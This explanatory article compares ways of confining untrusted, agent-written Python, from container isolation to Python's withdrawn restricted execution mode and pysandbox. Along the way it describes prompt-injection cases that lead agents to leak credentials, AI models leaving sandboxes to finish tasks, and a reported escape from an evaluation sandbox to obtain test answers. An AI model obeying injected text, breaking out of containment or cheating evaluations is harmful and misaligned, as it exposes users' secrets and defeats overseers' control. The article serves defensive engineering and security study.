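# Running untrusted Python: built-in restrictions and audit hooks compared with container isolation

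## What does a sandbox for agent-written Python have to stop?

Most people run Python with CPython, the standard interpreter, which is written mostly in C. A sandbox is meant to limit what running code can reach or use up. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, which describes the limits around the company's coding agent, gives the example of a job that organizes photographs. Its commands may read and change files in the pictures folder, but they can't upload anything because they have no network access.

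Python programs start without any such limit. The operating system runs each program under a user account, and the program can do whatever that user can do, including reading and deleting the user's documents, sending them over the network and starting other programs. This is tolerable when the user wrote the program or has reason to trust whoever did.

AI agents strain that arrangement. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for a step, carries out the step, and returns the result to the model. In some agents each step is a piece of Python. Hugging Face, which makes the agent library smolagents, prefers this design because code can nest one action inside another and keep an intermediate result for later. But Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, from the documentation of version 1.13, also warns that the library's code agent by default runs the model's code in the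 user's own environment. That code has the user's rights but is untrusted, meaning that nobody has checked it and it may do harm, by mistake or by design.

A person could in principle check the code before it runs, but people often stop looking closely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a research survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), locates the failure at the point where a system treats a model's output as ready to run without enough checking. Some mechanism therefore has to do the checking at that point when no person does.

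### The sales job

A small task, the sales job, makes the demands concrete. A company runs an application, itself a Python program, that holds a database password in an environment variable (a named piece of text that a program receives from the operating system when it starts). Someone asks the application's agent for the total of one file of sales figures, and the model writes this:

```python
import csv

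with open("sales.csv", newline="") as f:
    total = sum(float(row["amount"]) for row in csv.DictReader(f))
print(total)
```

The code may read `sales.csv` and return a number. It may not do any of the following:

- read other files, or the password
- open a network connection
- start another program
- use more than 256 MB of memory or 5 seconds of processor time

The limit on access to other files must make an exception for Python's own library, because `import csv` makes CPython load part of it from disk, and blocking that would also break legitimate programs. The limit on processor time counts only the time the processor spends running the code. A program that sleeps for an hour uses almost none, so the application also needs its own timeout if it needs an answer soon.

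The sales job calls for stricter limits than the usual settings for a coding agent, because adding up one column doesn't require broad access to files. OpenAI's Codex profile for ordinary work blocks the network but lets commands read whatever the user's account can read, since compilers and build tools need files from all over the machine. OpenAI acknowledges that configuration files containing API keys may stay readable as a result.

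The password is there because real agents have this problem. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* lists three failures it defends against, including secrets that a session inherits through environment variables. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026), OpenAI's kit for building agents separates the program that directs the agent from the place where generated code runs, and keeps credentials out of the place where the code runs.

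A sandbox does not ensure that the total is correct. If the model's code adds up the wrong column, it will stay within every limit above and still return a wrong number.

### Three sources of harm

A model can get the code wrong. In July 2026, Codex deleted the home directories of some users who had given it full access and switched off its automatic review, according to 24tv.ua's *Будьте обрежені*, which cites the technology site Neowin. To set up a temporary folder, the code was supposed to point `HOME`, the environment variable that names the user's home directory, at a new location, but it deleted the home directory itself. An OpenAI manager called this an honest mistake and said it happened very rarely. In the sales job, a mistake would more likely be an endless loop or a wrong path.

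Harm can also start in the text that the agent reads. A language model receives its task and its data as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in the data for an instruction, which is called prompt injection. For example, an agent might read the first rows of `sales.csv` to learn the column names, and one cell might contain a request to add the database password to the answer. The model may then write code that does so. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls this indirect kind of injection the primary threat to coding agents.

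Anthropic reports that attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 in a public benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Those rates are good for a model but too high for a security boundary. The company also describes an exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a harmful prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to send the contents of a credentials file to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that compare the model's actions with the user's wishes could not detect the attack because the request came from the user.

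The third source is code written to escape the sandbox. An attacker who has steered the model through injected text can ask for such code. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, assumes that a successful injection gives the attacker full control over what the agent does next, and concludes that "the model is not a security boundary". The paper is a design argument and reports no measured attacks, but its assumption is sensible for anyone who has to choose a barrier in advance. Hugging Face adds that such code can also come from a model that somebody has tampered with, which it considers very unlikely with well-known models, or from strangers who misuse an agent that is open to the public.

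An agent may break out of its sandbox even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic says it has seen its own models leave a sandbox to finish a task. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes what is probably the most serious case so far, in which OpenAI models broke out of an evaluation sandbox and into Hugging Face's production systems to get the answers to their test. The evaluators had removed the models' guardrails to measure their maximum capabilities, so the case shows that current models can do this but is little evidence of how often an ordinary agent would try.

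A barrier that covers only the routes programs commonly take can contain mistakes, but it may fail against hostile code. If an application replaces Python's `open` function with a version that accepts only `sales.csv`, code that uses a wrong path by mistake gets an error message. A hostile author who wants another file will look for a way to reach it without calling the replaced function, so the barrier has to block every such way.

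Running harmless code safely is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox will stop hostile code. Hugging Face reports that it used its own restricted interpreter on many kinds of task without ever seeing damage, but says on the same page that the interpreter is "certainly not watertight". Both can be true, because even a thousand ordinary sales jobs would never test the escape routes that hostile code would use.

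Even an application whose developers worry only about mistakes can't assume that mistakes are all its sandbox will have to stop. When a barrier blocks an agent's code, the error message goes back to the model, which writes another version. After a few rounds, what began as a harmless mistake may become an attempt to get around the barrier. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody had thought to write down.

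### Two places for a boundary

A process is a running program together with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the memory of different processes separate and controls the disk, the network and other hardware. A process must use a request to the kernel, called a system call, to get anything from outside its own memory.

A sandbox could set limits at several points as a program reads the sales file. The line `open("sales.csv")` calls a builtin, a function that every Python program has without importing anything. Another builtin is `eval`, which runs a piece of text as Python. The C code for `open` inside CPython passes the file's name to the kernel in a system call. The kernel checks the request against the user's permissions and, if they allow it, returns a small number that identifies the open file. Python wraps that number in a file object, which the program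 can then read from.

A sandbox can place a boundary inside the interpreter, before the system call. The application can remove or replace `open`, inspect the untrusted source text before running it, or install an audit hook, a function that CPython calls before certain operations. These are in-process restrictions, meaning they operate in the same process as the code they limit. They add little overhead, since no second process has to start, and they can identify which Python operation the code is attempting.

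In-process restrictions are weak because the agent's code, the function that restricts it and the database password all share one memory, and the kernel does not protect one part of a process from another. Deleting the environment variable beforehand may not help, because the application has probably copied the password into whatever object it uses to connect to the database. Native code, the compiled machine code used for the fast parts of many numerical libraries, runs outside the interpreter's control and can make system calls directly, bypassing any check on Python's `open`. In a post about running model-written Python in the browser, NVIDIA says that when an application passes the model's output to `eval` without any restriction, harmful code compromises the application and possibly the machine it runs on, and that such code can come from an injection or an error.

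The other place is between the process and the kernel. This is OS-level isolation, in which the kernel refuses the request whether it comes from Python or native code. It can also cover any program that the code starts, and NVIDIA bases its recommendation on this property. An agent application can inspect a command before running it, but once the command starts another process, the application can't monitor what that process does. Operating system controls apply to every process in the sandbox, however it began. NVIDIA is writing about agents that run shell commands, but the same reasoning applies to an interpreter, whose checks also end where another program begins. Containers, which are groups of processes that the kernel isolates from the rest of the machine, are a form of OS-level isolation.

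The kernel can check system calls, but a program can read a password already in its own memory without making one. The kernel also cannot distinguish the application's requests from those of the agent's code if both run in the same process. The sales job therefore has to run in a separate process for OS-level isolation to be of much use. That process has to start without the password, because a new process normally inherits a copy of its parent's environment variables. The kernel can then enforce all the limits on files, connections, other programs, memory and processor time.

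### How strong is a limit?

Where a limit stands does not settle how hard it is to get around. A developer who publishes as georgebuilds has proposed a scale for this, as part of a scheme for comparing agent sandboxes. The article in TechRadar, by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, dates the scheme to March 2026 and recommends it, but the scheme's own text is the better guide to what the levels mean. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* defines five, which network access illustrates well:

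| Level | Meaning | The ban on connections in the sales job |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing enforces the limit | The code has the user's full network access |
| 1, cooperative | The code can ignore, leave or undo the limit | A setting asks programs to send their traffic through a filter, and the code may disregard it |
| 2, software-enforced | A separate process or proxy enforces the limit; the code cannot get around it from inside, but the operator can change it | The system redirects all traffic to a filter that refuses it |
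| 3, kernel-enforced | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session | The kernel refuses the system call |
| 4, structural | The thing to protect is absent from the sandbox | There is no network device |

The scale's most useful feature is that it applies to each limit separately. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* gives E2B, a cloud service that runs agents' code in small virtual machines, a 4 for separating the code from the host but a 1 for handling secrets, because secrets enter the machine as environment variables that the agent can freely read. A sales job with its password in such a variable would be very strongly isolated from the host, but the agent could still read the password.

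The scores deserve some caution because the scheme is labeled version 1.0, pending community review, and TechRadar notes that nearly all the product scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. The levels also leave room for disagreement. TechRadar puts kernel namespaces, the Linux feature that gives a process its own view of files, processes or network, at level 3. The taxonomy itself puts them at level 2, and at level 3 only when combined with further kernel restrictions such as a system call filter.

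The hard case for Python is a restriction that software enforces inside the same process, because *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* gives it no fixed level. The definition of level 2 requires a separate process or proxy, but the taxonomy also assigns that level to some checks within an interpreter if the restricted code cannot bypass them. It rates isolation by an interpreter as a whole anywhere from 0 to 4, depending on whether a way out exists, and warns that a memory bug in the interpreter would expose the host. A restriction with any escape hatch can rate no higher than level 1. If the agent's code can reach and change the Python objects that enforce a restriction, that restriction is cooperative, however elaborate it looks.

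## What was Python's restricted execution mode, and why was it withdrawn?

From the mid-1990s until 2003, Python included an in-process sandbox called restricted execution mode. It replaced functions such as `open`, and the interpreter blocked untrusted code from inspecting certain objects so that the code could not use them to recover the functions it had been denied.

### Applets in the Grail browser

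Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, and his colleagues at the Corporation for National Research Initiatives began work on a web browser named Grail in August 1995. Grail was written in Python and could run applets, small Python programs that arrived with a web page. Van Rossum (1996), in *Grail*, contrasts applets with plug-ins, which ran with the user's full rights because the user had chosen to install them. An applet came with whatever page the user opened, so Grail had to stop it from overwriting or stealing the user's data without making it useless.

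Users could turn applets off, accept them only from hosts on a list, or accept all of them. Grail normally ran each host's applets in a separate restricted environment. An application that runs an agent's code faces much the same problem, except that it has no list of trusted hosts.

### How the padded cell worked

The Python manual's chapter *Restricted Execution* describes a trusted supervisor program that creates a "padded cell" with limited permissions and runs untrusted code inside it. The chapter prefers the name "restricted execution" to "safe-Python" because true safety is hard to define, but it states without qualification that the untrusted code "cannot break out of its cell".

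Code in the cell was ordinary Python. It called `open` by its usual name and with the usual arguments, but it got the supervisor's version of the function. Van Rossum distinguished mechanism from policy here: Python supplied the means of replacing functions, and each application decided what the replacements would allow. A supervisor for the sales job could have used `rexec`, the module that set up the cell, like this:

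```python
class SalesRExec(rexec.RExec):
    def r_open(self, file, mode="r", buf=-1):
        if file != "sales.csv" or mode not in ("r", "rb"):
            raise IOError("only sales.csv may be read")
        return open(file, mode, buf)
```

This follows an example in the module's documentation, where the replacement lets code write files under `/tmp`. That version rejects some harmless paths containing `..`. The reason given in the documentation is that when security is at stake, simple code that refuses too much may be better than general code that could hide a hole. The `RExec` class also had the methods `r_eval`, `r_exec`, `r_execfile` and `r_import`, restricted versions of Python's usual ways to run and import code.

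The method `r_open` has to call the real `open`, so the real function stays in the process, and the interpreter must determine which code may use it. Python keeps a frame for each running piece of code, which records its variables and current position. Each frame has a dictionary of builtins, which Python finds through a global variable named `__builtins__`. The interpreter treated code as unrestricted if this was the standard dictionary and as restricted otherwise. A function keeps the global variables of the module that defined it, so `r_open` ran with the supervisor's rights even when code in the cell called it.

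That link between a function and its module was also a danger, because Python normally lets code read a function's global variables. Code that could read `r_open`'s global variables could reach everything the supervisor's module could. The interpreter therefore denied restricted code access to `func_globals`, the attribute that holds those variables, and to `__dict__`, which holds the contents of a class or instance. Van Rossum wrote that restricted code could do nothing with a function except call it.

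Modules written in Python did not need to be banned, because they ran under the same restrictions as the untrusted code that imported them, and that code could in any case have included a copy of their source. Van Rossum saw the real danger in modules written in C. Untrusted code could import a C module only if it was on a list of harmless ones, such as `math`.

By default, restricted code could read and change the variables of any class instance it received. The `Bastion` module, which van Rossum planned to release with Python 1.4, limited this access by wrapping an instance in a stand-in that offered only some of its methods. According to Python's *Bastion*, a filter function approved or refused each attribute by name, and the default filter refused names that began with an underscore. An application could have used this to let untrusted code call one query method on a database connection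 while hiding the password stored in the same object.

In theory, restricted execution could have enforced most of the limits on the sales job. The class above allows access to one file, and according to the documentation, `RExec` could block network sockets. Grail's *Restricted Execution Mode*, from the browser's manual, lists preventing applets from running other programs as one of the main purposes. The supervisor would still have had to approve the C code inside Python's `csv` module and ensure that no object it handed over could be used to reach the password.

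Neither `rexec` nor Grail could enforce the limits of 256 MB and 5 seconds, because neither capped memory or processor time. A user could stop a runaway applet only by killing the whole browser. Van Rossum thought that a timer could cap processor time, at least on Unix, if it raised an exception that the applet could not catch. He considered memory harder to cap because it is not always clear which code the interpreter is allocating it for. Restricted code could also shut down the application by raising Python's normal exit exception, unless the supervisor caught it.

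### What new-style classes changed

Before Python 2.2, released in December 2001, built-in types such as `list`, which CPython implements in C, were separate from classes written in Python. Version 2.2 began to merge the two by introducing new-style classes, which inherit from a built-in type (usually `object`) and work in much the same way as built-in types. New-style classes also extended Python's introspection, its ability to examine its own objects, classes and call stack while running.

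In December 2002, a message on python-dev, the mailing list of Python's developers, showed that this had weakened the padded cell. In *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?*, Samuele Pedroni (2002) ran a tiny program in the cell that defined a class and then set an attribute on it. With an old-style class, the interpreter stopped the program with an error saying that classes are read-only in restricted mode. With a new-style class, the program ran without an error, because nobody had extended the read-only rule to the new kind of class.

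Van Rossum noted in the same thread that restricted code could therefore modify a new-style class that the supervisor passed to it, and any trusted code that later used the class would run with the changes. He pointed out that a program that ran untrusted code without the `rexec` module had the same hole if it gave that code access to a new-style class. Python still prevented changes to its built-in types, and he thought the hole would otherwise have been much bigger.

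Pedroni's example was one of several. In *new features for 2.3?*, Van Rossum (2003) traced most of the vulnerabilities in `rexec` to new kinds of introspection that the merger allowed and restricted mode did not block. Descriptors, which are objects that contain their own code for reading or setting an attribute, posed a related problem. Jeremy Hylton (2003), another Python developer, explained in *rexec.py unuseable* that untrusted code could use them to get the trusted interpreter to run its code without restriction.

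New-style classes made restricted execution much weaker, but there is no good evidence that it had been secure before. Andrew Kuchling, who had written the official tutorial on restricted execution, replaced it with a warning three days after Pedroni's message. The warning survives in *Remove rexec howto; it's kind of pointless now* (2005), the change with which he later deleted the file. He warned against trusting `rexec` because nobody had updated it for the new classes or ever exhaustively audited it for security. Van Rossum also acknowledged known security problems in versions before 2.2.

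### Why the developers chose removal

When a correspondent brought up a security hole in the `rexec` module in August 2002, Van Rossum repeated his usual advice, "don't trust rexec" (*Security hole in rexec?*, 2002). Someone objected that it was a very bad idea to advertise `rexec` to the public as safe while admitting on a developers' list that it was not, and proposed a warning in the manual.

By December van Rossum was inclined to remove the feature altogether, because someone might naively believe it was secure, use it to protect real data and suffer a break-in. Preventing that would take far more reviewing and testing than the developers had done. He also pointed out that Java's security features had received vastly more scrutiny and still turned out to have holes.

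Gustavo Niemeyer argued for keeping restricted execution mode. The problems he had seen came from changes to the language, and he expected fewer problems once its features matured. He also suggested leaving the basic support in the interpreter while a separate project developed a secure environment on top of it. He wanted to put a machine on the web for people to attack, with a hall of fame for those who broke in.

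Van Rossum was willing to see a separate "secure Python" project, but he did not believe that the core of Python would ever change slowly enough for developers to fix security problems faster than new code created them. Niemeyer replied that only major changes, such as the merger of types and classes, had affected restricted execution. "As far as you know", van Rossum answered. "Every change is a potential security hole." Python has gained new features in every major release since then, so the language never settled as Niemeyer had expected.

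On 6 January 2003 van Rossum made both modules raise an error when a program tried to use them. His log entry for the change to `rexec.py` (2003) begins "Sabotage rexec.py". In the public announcement, *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* (2003), he told anyone running anonymously submitted code with the modules to stop immediately, and said that the developers lacked the resources to fix them. The change took effect in Python 2.2.3 and 2.3. A later edition of the manual's chapter attributes the change to "known and not readily fixable security holes", but below that warning it keeps the sentence about code that cannot break out of its cell. Python 3.0 removed both modules. Brett Cannon's *PEP 3108* (2007), the plan for cleaning up the standard library, lists them as "deemed unsafe".

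### The applications that had relied on it

Within days of the announcement, Kuchling had emails from two users who both sounded a bit desperate for alternatives. In *Whither rexec?* (2003), he suggested running the untrusted code in a chroot jail, a Unix arrangement in which a process sees one directory as if it were the whole file system. Programs that used `Bastion` to share objects would be harder to adapt and might need a complete redesign, in which the untrusted code ran in the jail and communicated with the application through a single socket. Kuchling thought this redesign was probably a good idea anyway.

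The database server PostgreSQL had a more awkward problem because its PL/Python feature, which let users write functions in Python, depended on `rexec` to keep those functions away from the rest of the system. Sean Reifschneider (2003), in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*, warned the PostgreSQL developers a few days before the release of Python 2.2.3. One of them, Tom Lane, asked whether Python would offer a substitute. Van Rossum replied that it would not for the time being, because nobody had signed up to do the work and a fix would require "serious rethinking" of the new class code. Lane concluded that PostgreSQL had to either drop PL/Python or reserve it for people with full rights over the database, which he called a major reduction in its usefulness. One user was pleased because his group wanted functions that could open files.

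Advice about using older versions conflicted. Van Rossum told Lane that PostgreSQL could go back to Python 2.1.3, where the holes were smaller. But according to the Python 2.3 release notes, using 2.1 or 2.2 would not make an application any safer, because `rexec` had known bugs in both. The release notes are the better guide for running hostile code.

### Would another design have held?

Restricted mode let untrusted code use any feature of an object except those the interpreter blocked, so anything the developers added to Python was available to that code until someone thought to block it.

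Zope 3, a web application server then in development, already used the opposite default. It wrapped objects in security proxies written in C, and code could read an attribute through a proxy only if a security checker approved, so a new attribute was inaccessible until somebody allowed it. Van Rossum thought that the approach "seems quite safe", though he disclaimed any knowledge of security. He noted that, for convenience, an object's text form bypassed the checker, so programmers had to keep sensitive information out of it. The proxies still depended on the interpreter for part of their protection. They did not use the `rexec` module, but they did use the underlying ability to replace builtins, as van Rossum (2003) explained in *Capabilities in Python*.

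Opinions differed on whether restricted mode could be repaired. In the *Python* chapter of his guide to secure programming, David Wheeler calls `rexec` and `Bastion` "fundamentally flawed", with holes that nobody could fix. Hylton thought reconciling `rexec` with new-style classes would be really difficult, but that a new mechanism could perhaps build on parts of the old one. Van Rossum wrote on the day he disabled the modules that he hoped restricted mode would work again, and that the obstacle was mostly a lack of time to think about it.

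Wheeler's verdict fits `rexec`, but it does not settle whether other designs could work. The modules failed while Python kept growing and no one was responsible for keeping the restrictions up to date. A scheme that blocks operations by default and has permanent maintainers might have lasted longer. Van Rossum had a favourable impression of Zope's proxies, but that does not show they would withstand determined attackers.

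In February 2009, Python's developers discussed a new patch for restricting code, and maintenance was again a concern. Benjamin Peterson (2009) reminded van Rossum that new-style classes had broken `rexec`. One objection was that even if the patch closed every hole in the current Python, the developers would have to maintain it as the language changed. Later attempts to confine code inside CPython, such as pysandbox, faced the same burden.

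## Can ordinary Python confine code by hiding its dangerous functions?

Restricted execution mode depended on checks inside the interpreter, and Python 3 no longer has them. Developers who want something similar often turn to `exec`, the builtin that runs a piece of text as a program. The caller can give `exec` a dictionary to hold the program's global variables. According to CPython's *Clarify eval() doc from library/functions*, a change to the manual, Python adds the standard builtins to that dictionary only if it has no entry named `__builtins__`. A caller can therefore supply an empty entry in advance:

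```python
exec(generated_code, {"__builtins__": {}})
```

In *Beware eval()*, a 2001 reply on a mailing list for learners, Reilly recommended hiding dangerous functions from code run with `eval`, which runs single expressions. He showed that an attempt to import a module then failed, and judged the result "fairly safe".

The sales job fails on its first line under this restriction, because `import csv` relies on a builtin named `__import__`. The job also needs `open`, `sum`, `float` and `print`. Harmless functions disappear along with dangerous ones, as Execute Program, a site with programming lessons, demonstrates with `len`. The application has to hand back whatever the job needs, with a check around anything risky:

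```python
import csv

def open_sales(name, **options):
    if name != "sales.csv":
        raise PermissionError("this program may read only sales.csv")
    return open("sales.csv", newline="")

def import_csv(name, *details):
    if name != "csv":
        raise ImportError("this program may import only csv")
    return csv

allowed = {"__import__": import_csv, "open": open_sales,
           "sum": sum, "float": float, "print": print}
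exec(generated_code, {"__builtins__": allowed})
```

The sales job prints the right total with these five entries. The model's code stops with an error if it uses a wrong path or tries to import the modules that Python programs normally use to read environment variables, open connections or start other programs. Nothing here limits memory or processor time.

### Why a hidden function stays within reach

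Emptying the dictionary removes names, but the functions themselves stay in the process, just as the real `open` did under restricted execution mode.

Python's introspection offers other ways to reach an object. Every object links to its class, and every class links to the classes it inherits from and those that inherit from it. Code follows these links by reading attributes, which is part of the language's syntax and needs no builtin. Even a program with no builtins can therefore create a number or an empty list and follow links from it to the rest of the interpreter.

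The Python Wiki describes a program that receives one open file and nothing else. The program could get the file object's class and, in the Python of that time, use it to open any other file. The objects in `allowed` have similar links. Restricted execution mode also hid a function's global variables, but current Python doesn't.

Errors provide another route. When an error occurs, Python builds a traceback, a record of the calls in progress, to show programmers where it happened. The traceback refers to the frames of those calls, including the application's own frame, because the application called `exec`. One of that frame's variables may hold the password.

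Some ordinary Python features also run code that the programmer never called. Python Security, a set of notes on the interpreter, gives the example of a string that refers to a Unicode character by name, which makes Python import a module. The notes advise against building any sandbox inside CPython because the attack surface is too large.

Python's developers do not treat these routes as bugs. In November 2020, someone reported that code run by `eval` could still access the default builtins, and called this a security hole. Heimes (2020), in *security hole in eval()*, replied that `eval` was never guaranteed to prevent this. The reporter believed that the specification let callers restrict access through the second argument, but Victor Stinner (2020), another core developer, answered that the language reference contained no such guarantee and closed the report as "not a bug".

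Python's developers were slow to make this clear in the manual. In May 2024 DanielRuf (2024) pointed out that it had no warning about unsafe use of `eval` and `exec`. The developers later added a warning that both functions execute arbitrary code. StanFromIreland (2026), in *Warn that overriding __builtins__ for eval is not a security mechanism*, argued that the nearby explanation of `__builtins__` gave the impression that readers could ignore this warning, and the explanation was corrected in March 2026. One reviewer objected to saying that untrusted input could "easily" cause a vulnerability, since that depends on the application. Another reviewer, Ned Batchelder, wanted blunt wording because the people who need the warning would not understand the subtleties. The developers kept "easily" and made the same change in the manuals for Python 3.13 and 3.14.

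### pysandbox

A sandbox could also hide the attributes that let code escape. A developer known as Tav tried this in `safelite.py`, a small sandbox that grew out of the February 2009 discussion about reviving restricted mode. According to the Python Wiki, `safelite.py` removed dangerous builtins and the attributes that lead to other classes or to a caller's variables. Tav challenged Python's developers to break it.

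Stinner broke `safelite.py` almost at once and later took up the idea himself. He dates it to 2010, but tav (2009), in *Challenge*, announced on 23 February 2009 that Stinner had won the prize for breaking it. Stinner had used a builtin that Tav had left in place to write a file to disk. Tav issued a version without that builtin the same day. He said it would have been easier to remove every builtin except the basic types, but he found the harder version "way more interesting".

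Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, recalls that the quick defeat didn't discourage him, because he thought there was a real need for a Python sandbox. He published version 1.0 of his own sandbox, pysandbox, in June 2010. Nick Coghlan (2013), a core developer who took part in the same discussion, described it as Stinner's attempt to prove the doubters wrong and to replace the long-defunct `rexec` and `Bastion` with something more robust. Stinner wrote that he originally planned to put pysandbox into CPython once it was safe and stable. As a first step, he proposed adding an immutable dictionary type to Python, but the developers rejected it.

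His message *Python jails* describes the design of pysandbox. Untrusted code ran in an empty namespace, Python's term for a table of names. pysandbox wrapped outside objects in read-only proxies, used a list to control which modules and which parts of them the code could import, and hid some of the attributes used for introspection. It also blocked arbitrary bytecode, the low-level instructions that CPython translates a program into before running it. CPython does not check that bytecode is safe.

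In early 2010, before the first release, Stinner examined the Python sandbox that Google supplied with App Engine, its service for hosting web applications, and reported seven vulnerabilities in an hour. Stinner (2010), in *Challenge*, relayed Google's reply that he had misunderstood what he was testing. The Python code was a tool for developers that imitated the real sandbox, which worked at the level of the operating system. A participant in the same thread had already guessed that the Python layer was mostly there to tell programmers what they could and couldn't do.

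Attackers had plenty of opportunity to test pysandbox, because Stinner used it to run a chat bot on a French Python channel. The bot would execute any code that people sent it, and most of those who used it were looking for a way out. His account of what they and others found covers several kinds of flaw:

| When | What went wrong | What Stinner did |
|---|---|---|
| Three months after version 1.0 | Code could alter the dictionary of builtins and so tamper with the sandbox's own functions | Blocked common operations that remove entries from a dictionary |
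| Just after that fix | Another method could alter the same dictionary | Blocked the method |
| Seven months later | The timeout did not stop heavy computation in C, and a known bug could crash the interpreter | Removed the timeout and blocked an attribute involved in the crash |
| 2013 | An error message could reveal lines from any file on the disk | Blocked the builtin that produced the message |
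| 2013 | A traceback led to the variables of trusted code | Blocked three more attributes |

Attackers found the last two holes in less than a day during a security challenge. By then Stinner had been closing holes for about three years, and he knew the interpreter well enough to modify it. Finding two new holes so quickly suggests that many more remained.

CPython's own limitations and bugs made some of the fixes awkward. Stinner wanted to protect the builtins with his own dictionary type, but the interpreter's C code required a real dictionary, so he had to forbid operations on all dictionaries. He later changed CPython 3.3 to accept other types for the builtins. On CPython 2.5, he had to switch off the protection against the crash because of another CPython bug.

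### Why Stinner gave up

In November 2013 Stinner told Python's developers that pysandbox was "broken by design". The first of his two reasons was that too much code had to be free of mistakes. He regarded the error-message flaw as proof that nobody could put a sandbox in CPython. He had blocked `open` and the class of file objects, yet a function with no obvious connection to files could still read them. Nobody else would have accepted a change to CPython that stopped its error messages from quoting source code.

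He argued that a security product should rest on a small body of carefully audited code. But pysandbox relied on the whole core of Python, and just two of the core's directories held more than 126,000 lines of C in Python 3.4. One bug anywhere in the core could be enough for an escape.

This flaw shows why a list of forbidden functions is so hard to complete. To include this one, Stinner would have had to know in advance that reporting an error could involve reading a file, and he would have had to foresee every indirect effect of every other function in the core. Still, "proof" is too strong a word for a single flaw, which he fixed in the next release, version 1.5.1.

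His other reason was that, in his view, the protections had made pysandbox useless for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`. It could not build a proxy for every kind of object, so an application could not simply share its data with the sandboxed code. Programmers could not turn off one protection to get a feature back, because the security depended on all of them. In the message, he gave deleting a dictionary entry with `del` as an example of a basic feature that pysandbox blocked. The project's documentation lists `del` as permitted, so this restriction may have varied between versions.

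Each reason makes the other worse, because closing another hole usually means forbidding another piece of ordinary Python. The sales job would have run into this problem early, because the optional features listed in Stinner's README for *pysandbox* include modules for dates, mathematics and regular expressions, but not `csv`. An application could have added `csv` and permission to read `sales.csv` through separate settings, but Stinner warns in the README that pysandbox does not protect against vulnerabilities in modules an application makes available.

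Stinner had already started to move away from the original design by running the untrusted code in a child process. The README lists defaults for this setup that are close to what the sales job needs: a 5-second timeout, 200 MB of memory and no further processes. Input and output are also limited to 64 KB each. If the application switches the child process off, it loses the timeout, the memory limit and the ban on starting processes, and a crash is no longer contained. As far as the README indicates, the limit on input and output still applies. Using a child process also meant that the application had to convert every object into plain data before sending it across, and errors became harder to trace.

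Several companies had contacted Stinner about using pysandbox in production. Christian Tismer had been about to use it himself until he saw its flaws. Tismer (2013) also quotes Guido van Rossum, who called the announcement courageous and added that "negative results are also results". Stinner archived the project in 2019, with a notice that users should run Python inside a sandbox instead of building a sandbox inside Python.

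### Crashes and endless loops

Hiding functions doesn't protect against interpreter bugs that untrusted code can trigger. A segmentation fault occurs when a program tries to use memory it has no right to and the operating system stops it. The cause is usually a mistake in C code, and an attacker who can control how the program uses that memory may be able to do more than crash it. Coghlan, quoted in Fijalkowski (2013), therefore argued that developers should treat any such fault as a vulnerability that nobody has exploited yet. He thought CPython was still far from immune to crashes caused by legal Python code.

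CPython's source has included a directory of programs known to crash it, which the pysandbox README cites for examples. When another developer proposed a sandbox inside CPython in 2016, Stinner warned that known crashes still affected the latest version (quoted in Fijalkowski, 2016, *Challenge*). Fijalkowski added that he had tried and failed to talk Stinner out of pysandbox at the beginning.

Some crashes happen before the untrusted program starts. Storchaka (2018), in *Stack overflow when parse long expression to AST*, noted that a long expression could crash `exec`, `eval` and `compile` in Python 3.7 while the interpreter was still preparing the code. Restricting builtins has no effect at that stage. The untrusted code shares a process with the application, so a crash stops both.

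Code can also use up memory or time without exploiting a bug. In *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, one participant gave the example of a loop that builds lists, each twice as long as the one before. An endless loop needs no builtin, and a model writing code for the sales job could produce one by leaving out the line that advances a counter.

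An application might try to enforce the limit of 5 seconds with an alarm signal, a message from the operating system that interrupts a process. When the signal arrives, CPython sets a flag and runs the application's Python code for handling it later, for example before the next bytecode instruction. The Python documentation's *signal* page warns that a long calculation in C, such as matching a regular expression against a large text, may therefore run for an arbitrary amount of time despite any signals.

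The sales job as written would not cause this trouble, because `sum`, although a C function, has to return to Python code for each row. A different program could spend minutes inside one C call. This weakness led Stinner to remove pysandbox's original timeout. Even when the application's response runs in time, it normally stops the code by raising an exception, which untrusted code can catch.

### Is it impossible, or only difficult?

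One participant in the forum thread was not convinced by Stinner's account. He complained that people kept calling an internal sandbox impossible but gave only examples of ways around particular restrictions. To him, these looked like fixable implementation errors, and he wanted "to see a really unsolvable problem". He suggested that Python could add proper proxy objects like JavaScript's, and perhaps memory limits. A sandbox could also use audit events, which Python added after pysandbox, to watch for dangerous actions instead of guarding every object.

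Nobody in the thread produced one, and there isn't one in the history of pysandbox either. Stinner had an answer to each flaw, though sometimes the answer was to remove a feature. He replied that the sceptic should write a sandbox and ask other people to break it.

Such a test can show that a design is unsafe, but not that it is safe. In an earlier thread, *Reviving restricted mode?*, Morland (2014) cited Schneier's Law, which holds that anyone can invent a security system that they can't break themselves. In *Untrusted code execution*, a contributor made much the same point by describing another proposal as code that "hasn't yet been compromised".

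Coghlan's reply was the most useful because it separated the language from the program that runs it. He wrote that Python the language can be sandboxed, but that CPython cannot be sandboxed from within because of its implementation and its powerful introspection. A different interpreter could follow most of Python's rules without containing any code that opens files or connections. Hostile code could inspect every object in that interpreter and still find no way to open either. CPython always contains such code, so a sandbox inside CPython has to block every route to that code.

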